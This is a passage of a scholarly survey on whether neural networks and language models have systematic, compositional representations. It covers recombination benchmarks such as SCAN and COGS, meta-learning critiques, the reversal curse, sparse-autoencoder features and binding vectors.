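Inferential promiscuity comes closest to what theorists of belief require. Fodor's definition requires that a belief interact with other beliefs and desires, and Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include the conclusions a believer tends to draw. On either theory, a state that only drove one reflex would be a poor candidate for a belief. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues chiefly mean logical inference, by rules that depend on the form of the premises. Learned associations or calculations over a map could meet the weaker requirement that a belief be available for many purposes. An unstructured state could also meet it if it had enough connections to other states, although each new use would need its own connection.

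## Tests of recombination in trained networks, 1994 to 2026

A creature whose beliefs had no parts could behave exactly like one whose beliefs shared parts, if it had a separate connection for each use of each belief. The difference would show only when it learned something new. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the example Evans used to make this point, a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. One speaker knows what each of the 20 words contributes to a sentence, and another has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. They agree about every sentence until both learn a new one, "*z* is F", which contains a new name. The first speaker can then also understand "*z* is G" and "*z* is H", but the second cannot.

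Researchers can run this kind of test on a neural network because they choose its training data. Since the 1990s, they have used such tests to score networks on systematicity.

### Hadley's three grades

Hadley proposed in 1994 that a network's systematicity depends on how much the sentences it can process differ from those in its training. Vegner and colleagues describe his three grades. A *weakly systematic* network can process new combinations of familiar words if each word is in a position it also occupied in training. After learning from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". A *quasi-systematic* network can also process sentences with embedded clauses, again if each word is in a familiar position. A *strongly systematic* network can also process sentences with words in positions where they never occurred in training. If "Mary" had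 appeared only as an object in training, the network could still process a sentence with "Mary" as the subject.

Both classical and connectionist explanations of systematicity needed the added assumption that the same constituents can change places. The strong grade tests this assumption. Chalmers's perfect score on 50 new sentences did not test it, because with only five names and 75 training pairs, every name had almost certainly appeared in both positions during training.

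An earlier analysis, *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, examined two networks that seemed to refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, one by Jeffrey Elman and one by Mark St. John and James McClelland. Hadley concluded that the networks of the time were quasi-systematic at best. Other researchers soon reported networks that achieved strong systematicity, so networks could achieve it in principle, but the standard ones did not do so reliably.

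### SCAN and COGS

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni applied these tests to modern networks in 2018 with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

The difficulty of this task depends on which commands the researchers leave out of training. If they leave out a random selection, a standard transformer makes no mistakes, but the test probably requires only weak systematicity. Even with 98 percent of the training commands removed, each test command without an "and" still appears in the training set about eight times on average, inside longer commands.

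In the "add jump" version, "jump" appears in the training set only on its own, while other verbs appear in all kinds of commands. The network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". Lake and Baroni (2023) report in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer got 99.27 percent of these wrong. It got 51 percent wrong when the new combination was "around right", and all of them wrong when it was "opposite right".

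Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's COGS, from 2020, uses English sentences, which the network translates into logical formulas. "A balloon was drawn by Emma" becomes

balloon(*x*₁) and draw.theme(*x*₃, *x*₁) and draw.agent(*x*₃, Emma).

This means that *x*₁ is a balloon and that Emma drew it in the event *x*₃. Of the 21 kinds of test in COGS, 18 put familiar words to new uses. For instance, a noun that was always a subject in training becomes an object, or a verb that was always active becomes passive. Lake and Baroni found that a standard transformer got only about 6 percent of these wrong. The other three kinds require new sentence structures. Training might include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", in which a phrase modifies the object, but no sentence like "The cake on the table burned", in which a phrase modifies the subject.

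Part of the failure on new structures came from the notation of COGS formulas. The number attached to each *x* is the word's place in the sentence, counting from zero, so "cake" is *x*₃ in the sentence about Noah and *x*₁ in the one about the table. If phrases in training only modify objects, a network never has to write a formula in which *x*₁ has a modifier, and a correct answer on the new structure also requires an unfamiliar use of the numbering. In 2023, Wu and others released ReCOGS, which weakened the link between numbers and positions, removed irrelevant symbols and separated the effect of a sentence's length from that of its nesting. The formulas kept their meanings, but the same kinds of network did much better on new structures. A later benchmark, SLOG, includes these corrections and adds 17 kinds of test.

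The architecture of a network also affects its score. In *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2026) trained 140 networks of seven designs to turn sentences into representations of the conditions under which the sentences are true. Networks of similar capacity did about equally well on the easy tests. On the hardest test of recombination, transformers did worse than *gated* recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and learn what to keep from the earlier words. A simpler recurrent network without gates did not have this advantage. Chalmers thought connectionists should show their critics a property that makes some networks more systematic than others, and this result is a step towards finding one.

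All these scores come from small networks trained for a single task, and they do not establish a limit on what large language models can do. Vegner and colleagues point out that strong systematicity is hard to test in a large model because researchers cannot tell which words appeared in which positions in its training data.

### A network that practises recombining

In 2023, Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer but changed its training to test whether a network could become systematic through practice, much as people get better at learning languages by learning several. They called their method *meta-learning for compositionality* (meta-learning means learning how to learn).

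The task involves a miniature language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. Four of its words name colours, so that "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three more words are functions:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "Blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

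The functions can also combine. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue green red green, because "kiki" moves the blue in front of the whole pattern "blicket" produces.

The network had about 1.4 million parameters, very few compared with language models. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language of four colour words and three function words. In each episode it received a set of translated examples and a new instruction to translate. Because "dax" could mean red in one episode and repeat something in the next, the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn to infer them from the examples. Its parameters did not change during testing, so its only information about a new language came from the examples in its input.

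For comparison, 25 people studied 14 examples and then translated ten new instructions with the examples still on the screen. The best of the trained networks got every instruction right when Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer. They also sampled its answers according to the probabilities it gave them, which allowed it to make mistakes as people do.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
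| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's errors resembled people's partly because Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in training with mistakes of these two kinds, at about the rate people made them. They also wrote a symbolic program with the rules and the same biases built in, and it predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The network predicted answers clearly better than the program only in a different experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. For this experiment, Lake and Baroni trained the network on some of these people's answers and tested it on the others'.

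A variant of the method reduced the network's errors to below 1 percent on the SCAN and COGS tests that use known words in new ways, but the network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and COGS's new structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the instruction is new. They also accepted that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars, although children may get better at combining words through other kinds of practice.

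Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the method to tasks in which a network combines transformations of two-dimensional shapes, such as moving and rotating them. They report that a small network trained in this way did better on these tasks than GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced.

### Where the trained network fails

Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply that Lake and Baroni's network is not systematic even in its behaviour. They tested a version trained only on correct answers, so none of its mistakes came from imitating people.

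They kept the study examples from the original experiment and generated 100 new instructions, varying which word stood for which colour. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. When the word for yellow had appeared only on its own in the examples, the network could translate "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice" (with English words in place of the invented ones), but it often failed on "red surround yellow after yellow thrice". The answer to the first is six yellow circles, so a network that confused the order of the parts would still have got it right. The answer to the second is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red, which the network gave in only 46 percent of the variations.

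Its accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. It was right 62 percent of the time when the held-out colour was green, but only 16 percent when the colour was yellow. Lake suggested shuffling the study examples, in case their order was to blame. This raised overall accuracy on the instruction from 46 to 64 percent, and accuracy with yellow to 41 percent. Goodale and Mascarenhas take the improvement as further evidence of fragility, because the order should not matter either.

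The network also struggled with rules slightly outside its training. It could not learn words meaning "repeat once" or "repeat nine times", although it could learn words for two to eight repetitions, less well for the higher numbers. The failure with nine may have been about length, because nine repetitions would have exceeded the longest answer in its training. Length does not explain the failure with "repeat once", or why a new network that had practised with every number from two to eight except four could not reliably learn "repeat four times".

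Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new Lake and Baroni's test languages were. Of the 200 languages used for validation, 179 had a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which word has which meaning. The network could have memorised these combinations and learned to fill in the words. In the worst of the test episodes, it answered only 41 percent of the queries correctly. It kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice", although the examples were enough to distinguish them.

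These results undermine the claim that the network is generally systematic, but they do not show that people would do much better, because nobody gave people the new instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not make the same mistakes, and someone who understands "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" would very likely understand "repeat four times". It is less clear whether people would also give uneven results with red and yellow, since 25 people answering ten questions could not have revealed such a pattern.

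Meta-learning produced a network that recombined familiar rules much better than one trained in the ordinary way, but it still failed in ways that depended on exactly what it had practised. Meta-learning therefore does not yet produce systematic minds reliably, as a rival to the classical explanation would require.

### The reversal curse

Large language models can learn a fact stated in one order and fail to recall it in the other. In 2023, researchers further trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models could not answer, and Hawthorne's name was no more probable than a random one. The researchers called this failure the *reversal curse*. They found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name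 the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Their post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* suggests that this difference arises because texts less often mention the parent first.

Reversing a statement is not always a fair test, since "John loves Mary" gives no reason to believe that Mary loves John. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task with an inverse relation. A model learns that *a*R*b* and must then predict *a* when given *b* and R⁻¹. If R is "is the mother of", then R⁻¹ is "is a child of".

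A language model with the reversal curse resembles the punctate minds that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought could not exist, but they were concerned with which thoughts a mind can have. A model can process "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" in either order, and if the statement is in its prompt, it can usually answer questions in both directions. It fails when it has to retrieve the fact from its weights in the reverse direction, so the curse affects what would be the model's stored beliefs more than its ability to represent the proposition. Small models may fail even with the fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) found that a small GPT-2 model, given "The son of Michael is John", tended to continue "The father of John is" with "John".

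The reversal curse is weaker in newer models but has not disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as *known* only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except when the models chose from a list of answers. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

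Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts but cannot always retrieve them. That seems right, but it does not show that a model stores each fact in a form it can use in both directions. Given a list of possible answers, the model can start from each name and check the fact in its familiar direction. A model that reasons before answering can do the same without a list. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it can think of Tom Cruise, recall his mother's name and see that it matches. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that training a model to propose and check candidates helped, although strict reversal from stored knowledge remained difficult.

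Other researchers have tried to remove the reversal curse through training. In some methods, the network learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence, so it sometimes has to predict the earlier name from the later one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such methods improve reversal only if the training makes the network predict the earlier name. In the networks' internal states, they found little sign of a single representation for both directions. The evidence was consistent with the networks storing each fact twice, once for each direction, which is how a mind without shared parts would become systematic. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, changed the architecture instead. Their network, based on a design that learns by predicting internal representations, overcame the curse without specially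 arranged data. It generalised even better with memory layers that kept concepts separate.

Even if the reversal curse persisted, it would not prove that a model's stored facts lack constituents. Each entry in a printed telephone directory contains a name and a number, but the entries are sorted by name, so it is hard to look up a person by number. People similarly struggle to recite the alphabet backwards. On a dispositional theory, a model that can name a man's mother but cannot name her son when given her name may be in between believing and not believing that she is his mother, whatever the structure of its internal states.

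### Behaviour and inner structure

These tests all measure behaviour, so a high score is evidence of structured representations only if no simpler method could have produced it. Vegner and colleagues compare the problem to one in animal psychology. Researchers tested whether animals understand *same* and *different* by showing them, say, two red shapes and having them choose between another matching pair and a mismatched pair. Some animals solved such tasks by responding to how much variety a display contained, without comparing relations. SCAN has a similar weakness. Critics argued soon after its release that simple modelling tricks could achieve good scores without structured representations.

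Even a test that a network could not pass by shortcuts would not establish the network's inner structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has only four sentences, *a*R*a*, *a*R*b*, *b*R*a* and *b*R*b*. They allow that each mind might store the four as an unstructured list, which may be the most efficient way. But they argue that the list does not explain why all of these minds have exactly these four sentences, whereas an analysis into two names and a relation does. This defends the challenge, but if a list can realise a systematic mind, the constituents belong to the best description of the mind and need not be physical parts of its states. Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed that they were physical parts.

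Failure is no more decisive, since people also fail. Participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment answered wrongly about a fifth of the time with all the examples in view. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that someone may have a systematic ability and still make mistakes when using it, for instance because of a bad experience with a person named Bill. Linguists call the ability *competence* and its use *performance*. The distinction is reasonable, but it has to apply to networks as well. Woydt and colleagues suggest looking at the kind of mistake. A person who gives one circle for every word is applying a wrong rule consistently, while a network that fails mainly when the colour is yellow is not applying any obvious rule. Erratic mistakes are better evidence against a general rule, but they could also come from a faulty step between a structured representation and the answer.

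Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Seijin Kobayashi and others trained in 2024 on tasks that each combined several hidden variables. It did well on tasks like those in its training but failed on new kinds of combination, even though a probe could read the hidden variables from its activations. When Kobayashi's team added a second network that took those variables directly as its input, the system could handle the new combinations too.

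## The search for reusable features inside networks, 2013 to 2026

Kobayashi's team knew which hidden variables to look for because they had designed the tasks. Nobody knows this for a network trained on ordinary text, so much of the search for reusable parts in these networks has relied on the guess that each concept is a direction in activation space.

### Concepts as directions

The guess that networks represent properties as directions became popular in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied networks that learn one fixed vector for each word. They took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman". The nearest vector, excluding those for the three words used, was the one for "queen". *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) treats this work as a classic example of composition, with properties such as gender and plural as directions. The *linear representation hypothesis*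 extends the idea to neural networks in general. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the claim that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces.

The hypothesis suggests a test. Suppose a network represents a red square by adding a vector for red to a vector for square. Then

red square − blue square = (red + square) − (blue + square) = red − blue.

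The shape cancels out, so red circle − blue circle must give the same result. Olah compares several codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Here is the test applied to small versions of three of these codes.

| | Local code | Compositional code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
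| Red circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| **Red square − blue square** | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| **Red circle − blue circle** | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Only the compositional code passes. It has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, so red contributes the same thing to both red objects. The local code has a unit for each whole object, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's network with its node for "A&B". A probe that adds the first and third numbers of the local code would detect red objects perfectly, but Olah warns that this is no reason to think the code has a "red" feature. The dense code represents four objects with two units and places each colour at two opposite corners of a square, so no linear probe can separate the red objects from the blue ones.

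An additive code makes the vectors for new combinations predictable. Four colours and four shapes give 16 combinations, and the vectors for seven suitably chosen ones determine the other nine. A network with a local code would have to learn all 16 separately.

Trained models partly pass this kind of test. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) examined models that turn a whole phrase into one vector. In models from Google and Mistral, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "ball is red-colored", but it was closest to the vector for "red-colored ball". In an OpenAI model, the sum was not clearly closer than "ball is red-colored". Addition ignores word order, so it cannot be the only way these models combine words.

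Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, withhold some combinations of attributes and try to rebuild their vectors from the rest. They think that the claims made for the word vectors of 2013 were excessive, but that transformers go too far the other way by putting no real limit on how much context can shift a word's meaning. If they are right, this is evidence against transformers having constituents, because a constituent must contribute approximately the same thing wherever it appears.

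*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the vectors for whole words with the sums of the vectors for their fragments, and found that model families differ. In the Aya and Gemma models, a linear map could align the sum with the whole-word vector. In Llama models, the match was poor unless the model had processed the fragments together, and then it was close in the middle layers.

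### More features than dimensions

A space with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model deals with far more concepts than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose a network reads each feature by multiplying its state by that feature's direction, number by number, adding the products and replacing any negative sum with zero. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are active, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects both at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel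 out and it detects nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this overlap *interference*. It does little harm if features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once.

Olah argues that superposition and composition compete, though they are easy to confuse because both spread information over many units. Ten units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. They can represent either 1,024 unrelated items that never combine or only ten features that combine freely, because each combination of features needs its own state. If many combinations never occur, a network can do some of both by using the spare states for other features.

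A distributed representation may therefore have no reusable parts, as in the dense code. Vegner and colleagues suggest that this conflict between storing information compactly and recombining its parts freely may be why transformers sometimes have systematic representations and sometimes rely on shortcuts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To recover features from superposition, researchers most often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activation vectors of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer. In the version that Templeton and colleagues later applied to a much larger model, the method has four steps:

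1. The researchers run text through the language model and record the activation vector **x** at each token.
2. An encoder calculates a strength for each feature, *fᵢ* = ReLU(**eᵢ · x** + *bᵢ*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are many more features than dimensions in **x**.
3. A decoder has a direction **dᵢ** for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector **c**, to get a reconstruction, **x̂** = **c** + Σ *fᵢ***dᵢ**.
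4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖**dᵢ**‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets its size. The penalty includes the length of **dᵢ** because training could otherwise shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Training produces a large dictionary of directions, and a few of them at a time add up to roughly the original vector.

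The loss does not refer to concepts or to how the language model uses the directions. After training, researchers work out what a feature tracks from the text that activates it.

### Thirty-four million features

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They report that fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, while Chalmers gives a figure of around 100 for the largest autoencoder. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

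One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It responded to images of the bridge too, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

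Another feature from the same study looks more like a constituent. It was active on the names of code functions that perform addition, including those that add only by calling another function. The team prompted the model for the output of a function that multiplies its two inputs, given 1 and 2, and the model normally gave 2. When the team set the addition feature to five times its maximum activation, the model gave 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The model had applied addition to the numbers in the prompt, much as a classical machine would if someone replaced the multiplication sign with a plus sign.

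The dictionary was far from complete. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. They note that the model may combine other features to represent a concept that lacks its own. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder

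Larger autoencoders often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. The smallest of the three autoencoders had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Splitting is harmless if it reveals finer distinctions that the model makes. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a punctuation feature may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no general punctuation feature even if that is the one that matters to the model's behaviour. *DECODE* (2026) describes splits with no meaningful boundary, such as two features that respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms.

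Splitting features can lower the loss even when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and others, who considered 100-dimensional vectors from two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features.

*Absorption* is a more serious problem, because it leaves gaps in a feature's coverage. David Chanin and others studied an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, in which one feature responded to words beginning with S but not to the word "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the "short" feature's contribution, the model's score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 points relative to the other letters. Removing any other feature changed the score by less than 0.5.

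A simplified version of their analysis shows how the loss encourages this. Let **s** be the model's direction for an initial S and **t** its direction for the word "short", with the two perpendicular and of length 1. The activation vector for "short" is **s** + **t**. One autoencoder represents it with two features, **s** and **t**, and another with a single feature in the direction **s** + **t**. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the first autoencoder's penalty is 2λ and the second's is √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Their penalties are the same for other words that begin with S, so the second has the lower loss and training favours it. But the model uses **s** for every word that begins with S, including "short", and only the first autoencoder shows this.

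*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a loss that treats each activation vector separately. This loss doesn't reward an autoencoder for using the same feature whenever a concept recurs, though such reuse is one of the conditions for being a constituent. *C²R* adds a term that encourages consistency, which reduces both problems. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark in which absorption increased with dictionary size in every design except "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Researchers usually measure absorption with the first-letter task, as *Tree SAE* (2026) does, so it is unclear how common the problem is for more abstract concepts.

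A feature can also combine several concepts. If two concepts often occur together, an autoencoder can represent them with fewer active features by using a single feature for both. Patrick Leask and others took an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 and trained a second autoencoder on its 49,152 feature directions. The second autoencoder accounted for 55 percent of the variance in those directions, using about four of its 2,304 features for each direction. They interpreted the original features as combinations of simpler concepts but did not test whether GPT-2 uses the simpler ones.

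Other representations do not fit the idea of one direction per concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports that some language models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, around a circle in a plane. On such a circle, moving two days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of a layer's state that lay in the plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole state. But a circle alone is weak evidence that a model calculates by rotation, since GPT-2 had clean circles and answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

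An autoencoder represents a curve like this with many features, each responding to one stretch of it. This is a reason not to equate constituents with the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, but the network could still have constituents. A position on the circle could mean Tuesday wherever it occurs, and the model could reuse it to represent Tuesday's weather and Tuesday's meeting.

Autoencoders can also score well on standard tests without having learned much. Korznikov and others kept the feature directions at or near their random starting values and trained the rest of the autoencoder. Written descriptions of its features predicted when they would be active almost as well as for a fully trained autoencoder (0.87 versus 0.90). The two kinds also did equally well on one test of editing facts. Trained directions were clearly better in an experiment on how GPT-2 identifies which of two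 people a sentence refers to.

Networks trained on records of chess games provide a stricter test, because researchers know the position of every piece. Shi and colleagues report that features autoencoders extracted from a trained chess network reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, against 0.01 for features from an untrained one. Autoencoders evidently find information that a network has learned, but they missed some of it here, since simple linear probes scored 0.98 on the same test. A convincing description of a feature is also still poor evidence that the network uses that feature as a unit.

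### Measuring composition directly

Researchers can also propose a structure and measure how well a network's vectors fit it, rather than extracting features and interpreting them. In 2019, Jacob Andreas introduced *tree reconstruction error* for this purpose. A researcher specifies how each input divides into parts and chooses an operation for combining vectors, such as addition. An algorithm then searches for vectors for the basic parts whose combinations come as close as possible to the network's vectors for the whole inputs. The error is the average remaining distance. If the operation is addition, the error for the coloured shapes is 0 with the compositional code and 0.5 with the local code, whose vectors have length 1.

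The result depends on the choice of operation. Addition may fit badly because the network combines its parts in another way. An operation flexible enough to store a separate answer for every combination would fit any network perfectly. A low error is therefore informative only if the operation is simple or also works for combinations left out of the fitting.

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) applies a similar measure inside transformers that process short commands. For a modifier such as "twice", it estimates a single operation that should turn the vector for any basic command into the vector for that command done twice. The distance between the predicted and actual vectors is the *homomorphism error*. The paper reports that this error predicts how well a model handles new combinations, and that training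 a model to reduce the error improves how well it handles them. Some agreement between the predicted and actual vectors is automatic, because the vector for the whole phrase is the average of the vectors for its words, including the basic command.

Smolensky's tensor products are a more specific hypothesis, because they include roles as well as parts. McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, describes a way to test it that he and Smolensky, with Tal Linzen and Ewan Dunbar, published in 2019. They used networks that compress a list of digits into one vector and then write the digits out as words, in the original order or in reverse. The test has three steps:

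1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as "first" and "second", or "last" and "second to last".
2. They train a separate system to imitate the network's compressed vectors. It learns a vector for each digit and each role, binds them by multiplication and adds up the results.
3. They give the imitation to the second half of the original network. If the network still writes the correct words, the imitation has captured what that half of the network needs.

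McCoy reports very close tensor-product approximations for both recurrent networks and transformers, although nobody had designed them to use tensor products. This is better evidence of structure than a successful probe, because the original network can use the approximation in place of its own vector. It also shows that training alone can lead a network to a scheme like the ones Smolensky built by hand, for a simple task.

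The results for sentences were weaker. In the 2019 paper, the researchers also examined four networks trained on natural sentences. A "bag of words", which ignores word order, imitated the networks' vectors almost as well as more elaborate roles did. McCoy describes the later work on natural language as promising. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the hypothesis for language models and uses it to explain why a range of interpretability methods work.

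If the hypothesis is correct, autoencoders may hide real constituents. John bound to the role of lover and John bound to the role of beloved are different directions, separated by the same angle as the two roles. If the roles are at right angles, a researcher who compared the two directions would find no similarity, even though both contain the same vector for John. The researcher could find the shared part only by comparing many such pairs, because the same transformation would turn John the lover into John the beloved, Mary the lover into Mary the beloved, and so on.

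### Recurring concepts or microfeatures

A constituent must have its own meaning, recur in other representations and contribute the same thing to each. Many features have a meaning, but it is often less exact than the label suggests. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responds weakly to other bridges and monuments. Chalmers points out that a feature labelled "sycophancy" may be active when the model is being sycophantic, which it can be without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can flatter someone without having that concept. According to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), some apparent features may work like identification numbers, which encode information by reference and mean nothing by themselves.

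The Golden Gate Bridge feature clearly recurs, since it activates in several languages and for images. Absorption shows that other features do not recur reliably, but the "short" example suggests that the gaps are sometimes in the autoencoder's description rather than in the model.

The hardest thing to show is that a feature makes the same contribution in every context. A model that keeps mentioning a bridge may only be associating everything with it. The addition experiment is more persuasive because the feature changed one part of a calculation without changing the numbers. But Shi and colleagues caution that Templeton's team chose successful examples and adjusted the strength of the features by hand.

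Wes Gurnee and others offered more systematic evidence in 2026. They derived directions in a model's internal state from how small changes to that state affect the words it chooses. A combination of 16 of these directions accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector. Yet when they swapped this component for that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector instead had this effect in only 5 percent. The model evidently identified the concept mainly from a small, replaceable part of its state, at least when it was naming members of a category.

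Some features are therefore good candidates for recurring concepts, and researchers have causal evidence for them that nobody had for the microfeatures of the 1980s. Others fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of microfeatures well. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state" may jointly specify New York City, just as *has a handle* helps to specify *cup*, but we can't tell from them what the model represents about the city. A few features may even stand for whole propositions. Chalmers mentions one that seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. If a single direction represents this, it resembles state beta, which had complex content but no parts in the example of the organism with two detectors.

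Chalmers thinks a model cannot have a separate feature for every proposition. He expects that it must somehow combine concepts, such as *Australia* and *hot*, to represent that Australia is hot. A list of active features would not be enough, because if *Australia*, *Norway*, *hot* and *cold* were all active, the list would not show which country is hot.

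## How language models join features into facts, 2023 to 2026

If *Australia*, *Norway*, *hot* and *cold* are all active in a model, the model needs some way to mark that *hot* goes with *Australia*. It could add one tag to *Australia* and *hot* and another to *Norway* and *cold*. Since 2023, researchers have found tags of roughly this kind in language models and have altered them to make a model pair the wrong things.

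### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds a *binding vector* to the activations at each name and each country:

- Alice: **f**(Alice) + **b**₁, and France: **g**(France) + **c**₁
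- Bob: **f**(Bob) + **b**₂, and Thailand: **g**(Thailand) + **c**₂

Here **f** and **g** encode the identities of the person and the country, and **b**₁ and **c**₁ serve as matching tags. The model answers a question about Bob by selecting the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with Meta's LLaMA-30B. When they replaced the activations at the first country with those at the first country in another text, the model's answer about Alice changed to match the new country, but its answer about Bob did not change. They also altered the position information that attention uses, so that Alice's and Bob's activations appeared to have swapped places. This made almost no difference, so the pairing does not depend on where the finished activations are.

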